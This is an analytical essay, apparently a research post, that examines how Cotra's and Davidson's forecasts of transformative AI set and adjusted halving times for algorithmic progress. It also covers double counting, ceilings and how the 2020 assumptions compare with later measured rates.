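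Mark Xu, in a reply that the same post quotes, suggests that every algorithm uses compute well only within a certain range, much as older image-recognition methods had a ceiling on their accuracy. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only modestly better. Cotra's halving times could then be about right for the compute needed to match old results but badly wrong for the compute needed to reach new ones.

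Cotra could reply that the rise of deep learning was a breakthrough, which she treated separately from her halving times. She couldn't say this as easily about the Transformer, because Hernandez and Brown's efficiency gains already include it. Yudkowsky's test therefore succeeds as an argument against a constant multiplier, but it gives less support to his further claim that AI will probably arrive sooner than Cotra estimated. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before they reach the transformative level, the date depends on when somebody finds a better method, and we can't predict that from the test.

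### When growth in compute slows

A benchmark that uses little compute can miss most of the value of an improvement like the Transformer. Hernandez and Brown compared image-recognition networks that used at most 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's short-horizon requirement. A method that saved a modest amount of compute in their comparison could save far more at that scale, as the Transformer does, or nothing, as data filtering might, so a forecaster cannot tell from scale dependence alone whether to lengthen or shorten a halving time.

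It does link the two growth rates in the arrival formula. Suppose inventions made after the base year have the same advantage over base-year methods as the Transformer has over the LSTM, so their gain grows in proportion to C^0.33. Suppose also that other improvements, equally useful at every scale, halve the requirement every three years. The table shows how long closing a gap of 12 OOMs then takes.

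| Growth in physical compute | Resulting halving time | Years to close the gap | Years if the halving time stayed at 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 13 months | 14 | 14 |
| Doubling every two years | 24 months | 40 | 28 |

A forecaster who measured the 13-month halving time during the boom and assumed it would continue through a slowdown would predict a date 12 years too early. The delay arises because each discovery saves less when training runs are smaller, even if researchers make discoveries as fast as before. Whitfill and colleagues expect a separate delay from running fewer experiments. Both could occur together, which would delay the date further.

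More compute may also make such discoveries easier. Forethought argues that a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes harder to overlook as experiments get larger. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM with today's compute, but in a small test, good tuning of the LSTM might have hidden the difference. If so, limiting the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of physical compute, and restricting research while training runs kept growing would achieve less.

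Nearly all of this evidence concerns pre-training, but many of the largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. Forethought expects those gains to depend on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it, and small models often fail every time. Nobody has yet measured how much compute reinforcement learning saves at different scales, so forecasters can't quantify this dependence.

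## Choosing the size and direction of an adjustment, and how the 2020 choice fared

A forecaster with a measured halving time still has to decide whether to lengthen or shorten it for the transformative task, and by how much. Cotra lengthened it from 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2025 was about 3x a year, a halving time of under eight months. By that measure, she adjusted in the wrong direction.

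### Reasons to lengthen and reasons to shorten

| Reason | Effect on the halving time | When the reason fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of the progress on a proxy carries over | Longer | Developers also train directly on the target |
| A costly ability improves more slowly than the measured task | Longer | The task can do without that ability |
| Researchers mostly measure fields where progress is fast | Longer | The proxies come from a broad sample |
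| The trend reflects catching up with existing models | Longer | The estimate follows the frontier and leaves out distilled models |
| Growth in compute or research funding slows | Longer | AI does enough of the research to make up for it |
| The measured threshold is old and easy | Shorter | The proxy is itself at the frontier |
| Different fields contribute separate improvements | Shorter | Every field relies on the same few ideas |
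| The estimate leaves out post-training | Shorter | The proxy's scores and compute figures both include it |
| AI speeds up research | Shorter | Research has to wait for compute or experiments |

Choosing an adjustment requires estimating the size of each effect, not just counting the reasons on each side, because one large effect can outweigh several small ones. The sizes are easier to combine in halvings per year than in months.

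Suppose a proxy has a halving time of 16 months, or 0.75 halvings a year, and 60% of its progress carries over to the target. The target then gets 0.45 halvings a year, which is a halving time of 27 months. If direct work on the target adds 0.2 halvings a year and post-training, which the estimate left out, adds another 0.2, the total is 0.85 and the halving time is 14 months. A forecaster who adjusted only for incomplete carryover would have lengthened the halving time from 16 months to 27, although the three adjustments together shorten it slightly.

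### Counting one doubt twice

Cotra's two reasons for lengthening the measured halving times, proxies and sub-problems, can describe the same difficulty. For example, better language models may do little for motor control, which a forecaster can treat either as poor transfer from language or as slow progress on a separate sub-problem.

Suppose half of the compute for a transformative model goes into language, where the requirement halves every 16 months, and half into motor control, where it halves every 48 months. After six years, language needs 4.4% of its original compute and motor control needs 35%. The total has fallen fivefold, for an average halving time of 31 months. The requirement has halved 4.5 times for the language proxy and 2.3 times for the whole task, so the transfer share is 0.52.

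A forecaster who knew only the transfer share would also lengthen the halving time from 16 months to 31. If they then remembered that progress in motor control is slow and lengthened it again by the same factor of 1.9, they would get 60 months. That is too long, because even motor control has a halving time of 48 months.

To avoid this, the forecaster can either estimate one transfer share for the whole task or give each ability its own halving time and add up the compute. Using both adjustments makes sense only when they address different doubts. For instance, a language benchmark might overstate progress on real language work, so that the true halving time for language is 20 months instead of 16. Adding motor control separately then gives an average halving time of 33 months. The doubt about language adds only two months to that average because motor control already accounts for most of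 the remaining compute.

We can't tell whether Cotra counted the overlap twice, because she made one combined adjustment without a formula.

Some doubts are better handled by adjusting a different input to the forecast. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson added one order of magnitude to Cotra's median compute requirement because he thought AI able to do all cognitive tasks would be harder to build than transformative AI. A forecaster who thinks progress will eventually run out should lower the ceiling on total progress.

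Double counting can also make a forecast too fast. In his 2022 version of Cotra's model, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for faster progress partly because the measured rates miss software that makes chips run efficiently, such as compilers and libraries. This software doesn't change the number of FLOP in a training run, so the gain belongs in the price of compute. Cotra made such a correction in 2022. Hadshar reports that she raised her estimate of how much of a chip's capacity developers use from about a third to about a half. A forecaster who took her new hardware figure and also shortened the halving time for better libraries would count part of the gain twice.

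### From a range of halving times to a range of dates

Hobbhahn also thought Cotra's model was overconfident. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that it uses single fixed values for the halving times of compute prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time.

A fixed halving time can hide a lot of uncertainty about the date, as the earlier example shows, with its gap of 12 OOMs between GPT-3 in 2020 and an assumed requirement of 10^35 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster's median halving time is two years, with a 10% chance that the true value is below eight months and a 10% chance that it is above six years. A longer halving time always gives a later date, so each percentile of the halving time converts into the same percentile of the date.

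| Percentile | Halving time | Date if physical compute grows 3.6x a year | Date if physical compute doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 8 months | 2032 | 2040 |
| 50th | 2 years | 2037 | 2060 |
| 90th | 6 years | 2040 | 2080 |

With fast growth in physical compute, the dates range from five years before the median to three years after it, even though the shortest and longest halving times differ from the median by the same factor of three. Physical compute alone would close the gap by 2042, so slow algorithmic progress can't delay the date much further. The calculation has no comparable limit on how far fast algorithmic progress can bring the date forward. Using the single value of two years therefore mainly obscures the chance of an early date.

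The effect is clearer when the requirement is uncertain too. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 15 OOMs, and physical compute grows 3.6x a year. With the halving time fixed at two years, the possible dates are 2031, 2037 and 2041, so the chance of arrival by 2030 is zero. If the halving time is instead equally likely to be eight months, two years or six years, independently of the gap, only one of the nine combinations gives a date by 2030 (2028). The chance of arrival by 2030 rises to 11%, while the median date moves only from 2037 to 2035.

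According to Hadshar, Cotra's best-guess model gave about an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030. A range of halving times that included much faster progress would probably have raised that figure.

If a simulation draws a new rate from the range every year, fast and slow years largely cancel out. Over 17 years, uncertainty about the average rate shrinks to about a quarter, and the forecast is almost as narrow as one that uses a fixed rate. But most of a forecaster's uncertainty is about the long-run pace, so the simulation should draw one long-run rate for each run. It can then let that rate drift, which addresses Hobbhahn's point that the distribution should change over time.

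### Davidson's halved rate

Davidson gives more detail about his adjustment than Cotra does about hers. He starts from the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The AlexNet trend corresponds to continuous efficiency growth of 52% a year, and he estimates that research effort in computer vision grew by 20% a year. He divides the efficiency growth by the effort growth to get returns of about 2.5, then halves them to 1.25. He expects research effort to grow by 25% a year once investors and governments recognise how valuable advanced AI could be. Multiplying that rate by 1.25 gives efficiency growth of 31% a year, a halving time of 2.2 years.

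His first reason for halving the returns is Cotra's argument that researchers can't work on the target directly. He adds that progress towards AI that can do all cognitive tasks might match the average across all areas of AI, and that the areas people measure may be moving faster than the rest. In the other direction, he notes that some new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. People he spoke to also told him that language models had recently been improving faster than the ImageNet trend.

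He doesn't quantify these considerations. He halves the rate mainly to stay consistent with Cotra, so two of the best-known forecasts rely on the same judgement, and the similarity between their figures is not independent evidence for either.

Davidson gave the returns a wide range, from 0.8 to 5, in the version of his model that draws its inputs at random. With research effort growing by 25% a year, that range covers halving times from 3.5 years to just under 7 months. Progress of 3x a year would require returns of 4.4, which is near the top of that range. Cotra's range of halving times, 2 to 3.5 years, excludes that rate.

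Using the unhalved value of 2.5 would bring his date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks forward by about three years. The value also affects whether progress speeds up once AI does the software research itself. In a simplified version of his model, with a fixed amount of hardware and no bottlenecks, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last if returns are above 1, and more slowly if they are below 1. His adjusted value of 1.25 is only slightly above this threshold. Dividing by three instead of two would have put it below the threshold, at about 0.8.

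### Cotra's 2022 update and the tournament forecasts

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar quotes several corrections she made to hardware costs. The newest chip in 2020 was two to three times better per dollar than the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. Together these made compute about ten times cheaper than she had assumed. But she now thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely.

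Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the ten-year move. Davidson calculates that effective compute in Cotra's 2020 model initially grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold saving moves the forecast by less than three years. Faster algorithmic progress doesn't seem to explain the rest, since Hadshar's comparison lists Cotra's 2022 hardware figure alongside the old halving times of 2 to 3.5 years.

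The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Their median halving time of 1.6 years implies that training efficiency on ImageNet would improve about 13-fold between 2024 and 2030. One team calculated that if the AlexNet trend continued, the total gain since 2012 would rise from 382-fold by 2024 to 9,768-fold by 2030. That is a 26-fold improvement over the same six years, so the median forecast already assumed a slowdown.

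Hadshar reports that some forecasters on the teams expected slower progress because nobody seemed to be submitting new results to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard, because researchers were concentrating on very large models, or because training a good image classifier must take some minimum amount of compute. Others thought the technology was young enough for the trend to continue, or that shortages of compute would make efficiency more important.

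Several of the reasons for a slowdown apply only to ImageNet. If researchers lose interest in training image classifiers with less compute, the ImageNet trend will flatten, but the compute needed for a transformative model could keep falling. Hadshar's lengthened figure of 2.7 years therefore combined doubts about future work on ImageNet with doubts about whether the ImageNet trend applies to transformative models. A forecaster who wanted to adjust only for doubts about transfer should start from a rate that doesn't include the expected slowdown in ImageNet work.

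A more serious problem is that the tournament asked about training efficiency only up to 2030, while Cotra's model needs a rate up to 2100. Halving every 1.6 years from 2025 to 2100 would reduce the requirement by 14 OOMs, and nobody had asked the forecasters whether they believed that. Cotra's model limits the reduction to between 2 and 5 OOMs, but the tournament's rate would still have to hold for up to 27 years to reach those limits. Hadshar acknowledges that the two sets of forecasts are not very comparable.

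The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their inputs gave a later date, mainly because they expected less spending. With their medians, the model gave a 20% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2050, compared with 46% for Cotra. They expected the most expensive training run in 2024 to cost $35 million and the record cost to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every 2.5 years. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

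| Forecast | Halving time | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.22x to 1.41x |
| Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Tournament median for ImageNet, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5x |
| Davidson, 2023 | 2.2 years | 1.36x |

Hobbhahn's version gave a median of about 2036, compared with about 2052 for Cotra's. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, but he also lowered the compute requirement and reweighted the hypotheses. His halving times were shorter than Cotra's, but still about twice as long as algorithmic progress of 3x a year would imply.

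### Dividing the error

Astral Codex Ten uses a single figure for Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions about algorithmic progress: 1.3x a year, a halving time of about 2.6 years. The gap between 1.3x and 3x exists partly because Cotra lengthened the AlexNet halving time and partly because the AlexNet trend itself was only 1.68x a year.

Because growth rates multiply, the fair way to divide the gap is on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's adjustment accounts for

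log(1.68 / 1.3) / log(3 / 1.3) = 0.31,

or 31% of the error. The other 69% was there before she adjusted anything.

As an illustration, if the gap is 12 OOMs and physical compute grows 3.6x a year, arrival takes 17.9 years when the same three rates of algorithmic progress are applied at 1.3x, 15.4 years at 1.68x and 11.6 years at 3x. Starting from ImageNet's 1.68x instead of 3x adds almost four years, and lengthening the halving time, which lowers the rate to 1.3x, adds about two and a half more. Cotra's published date came from a full distribution of requirements and growth rates that change over time, so these figures are not corrections to it.

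The 31% figure depends on the measured rate being right. The Epoch AI newsletter post discussed earlier gives a range of 2x to 50x a year for current software progress. Cotra's adjustment would account for 60% of the error at 2x and only 7% at 50x. But the AlexNet halving time needed shortening at every rate in that range.

The direction of Cotra's adjustment mattered more than one would guess from the 31%. She lowered annual progress from 1.68x to 1.3x, in effect doubling the halving time from 16 months to about 32. If she had halved it to 8 months instead, she would have assumed progress of about 2.8x a year, very close to the later figure.

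Astral Codex Ten attributes the slow AlexNet rate to the task being easy. It argues that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and that frontier AI is a hard task. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the ImageNet equation gave very fast rates only near the limit of what the old methods could achieve. The later figure also comes from a different kind of model in a period of much greater investment, and either difference could have made progress faster.

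### The 2025 re-run of Davidson's model

In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer data. The original version of the online model predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040, and the update predicted about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the earlier date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those were the smaller of two major changes to the model.

| Change to the model | Predicted full automation |
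|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox based the lower requirement on estimates that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model puts about 6 orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Working upwards from 2.5%, Crox reduced the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox called this the more debatable of the two changes. The headline date of 2030 is an average over central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, which give dates from 2026 to 2035.

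Even the move from 2040 to late 2034 reflects more than faster algorithmic progress, because Crox also raised the growth of physical compute. Annual growth in effective compute rose from about 2.5x to about 12x. The part due to algorithms rose from roughly 1.25x to 3x, which is a little over half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Faster algorithmic progress alone might therefore account for about three of the five or six years. This estimate is rough because the model contains feedback loops and its growth rates vary, but it is about the size of the change Davidson found when he doubled the returns to research.

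Astral Codex Ten's growth figures differ from Crox's. It says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, and that the measured rate was 10.7x. Both sources calculate the measured rate by multiplying 3x for algorithms by the growth in physical compute, but Astral Codex Ten uses 3.6x for physical compute, while Crox uses 4x to 5x and rounds the total to 12x. In Astral Codex Ten's comparison, 3.6x is therefore both the total growth that the older models assumed and the measured growth of physical compute alone.

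The older assumptions are harder to reconcile, since one account gives 3.6x a year and the other 2.5x. They probably describe different periods. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise very quickly until 2025 and then to double only every 2.5 years. Davidson calculates that effective compute in her model grows by 0.36 OOMs a year, or 2.3x, from then on. The lower figure also fits her published forecast better, because a gap of 12 OOMs closes in 2053 at 2.3x a year, close to her median, but in 2042 at 3.6x.

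The share of the total error in growth that comes from algorithms depends on whose figures are used. With Astral Codex Ten's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about 77% of the shortfall, and slower growth in physical compute accounts for the rest. With Crox's figures, the split is close to even.

Davidson's model has no input for the rate of algorithmic progress, only for research effort and the returns to it. To get 3x, Crox left the returns at 1.25 and raised the growth of research effort to 2.4x a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Davidson's estimates of that growth in three fields ranged from 20% to 42%. Crox could have fitted the measured rate equally well by keeping Davidson's assumed growth in effort and raising the returns to 4.4.

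If fast progress came from rapidly growing research effort, it should slow when that growth slows, but if it came from high returns to that effort, AI that automates research would have a much larger effect. According to Epoch AI, some later estimates of these returns assumed software progress that was too slow. Correcting them makes runaway progress after automation look more likely, although the need for larger training runs could still hold it back.

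### Whether a better halving time would have been enough

Astral Codex Ten argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Whether this is true depends on her ceilings.

The table below starts from the same gap of 12 OOMs in 2020 and holds growth constant at the initial rates Davidson calculates for Cotra's model, 1.75x a year for physical compute and 1.32x for algorithms. The right-hand column applies Cotra's ceiling of 3 OOMs for the medium-horizon hypothesis, whose requirement is close to the one in this example.

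| Growth rates | Date with no ceiling | Date with a ceiling of 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2053 | 2057 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected to 3x | 2037 | 2057 |
| Physical compute corrected to 3.6x | 2038 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 2032 | 2036 |

Correcting either rate brings the date forward by about 15 years if there is no ceiling. With the ceiling, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change the date, because algorithmic progress reaches its 3-OOM ceiling by 2026 instead of 2045, but physical compute still has to provide the other 9 OOMs at the same speed as before. Someone who entered a perfect halving time into Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020 without changing the ceilings could have ended up with nearly the same forecast.

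The ceilings, which Cotra meant to hold until 2100, look too low if the language-model rate applies. At 3x a year from 2020, progress would have used up the 2 orders of magnitude allowed under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses in 2024, and the 3 allowed under the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses in 2026. Software progress shows no sign of having stopped, and the best guess in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter post is faster than 3x a year.

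### The later rate is also a proxy

Researchers measured the 3x rate on language models, using text prediction and benchmarks, and nobody has measured it on a transformative task. The rate refutes the assumption that language models would improve by only 1.3x a year, but it is much weaker evidence against Cotra's reasons for lengthening a halving time. Those reasons concern the difference between progress on a proxy and progress on the target, and faster progress on the proxy does little to show how large that difference is.

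Cotra's reasons for discounting measured progress and the later measurement for language models can both be right. Her reduction from 1.68x to 1.3x a year keeps about half of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. Keeping the same share of the 3x measured for language models gives about 1.74x a year, a halving time of 15 months. In the example with physical compute growing 3.6x a year, that rate closes the gap in 15.0 years instead of 17.9. If Cotra had started from language models, she could have kept her full discount for proxies and sub-problems and still forecast faster progress than the AlexNet trend.

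Nobody had published a long trend for language models in 2020, so some of this is hindsight. But her main source, Hernandez and Brown's paper, also gave halving times of six and four months for translation. Those figures were rougher, but translation is closer than picture labelling to the remote work she was forecasting. Giving them even a modest weight would have shortened her starting estimate. She discussed whether proxies in general would overstate progress, but which proxy she chose turned out to matter more.

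Cotra's figure of 1.3x a year could still be correct for the transformative task. If language models improve by 3x a year and developers make no direct progress on that task, 1.3x requires a transfer share of 24%. Her 2020 adjustment implied a share of about 50%, so defending her rate now means assuming a share about half as large.
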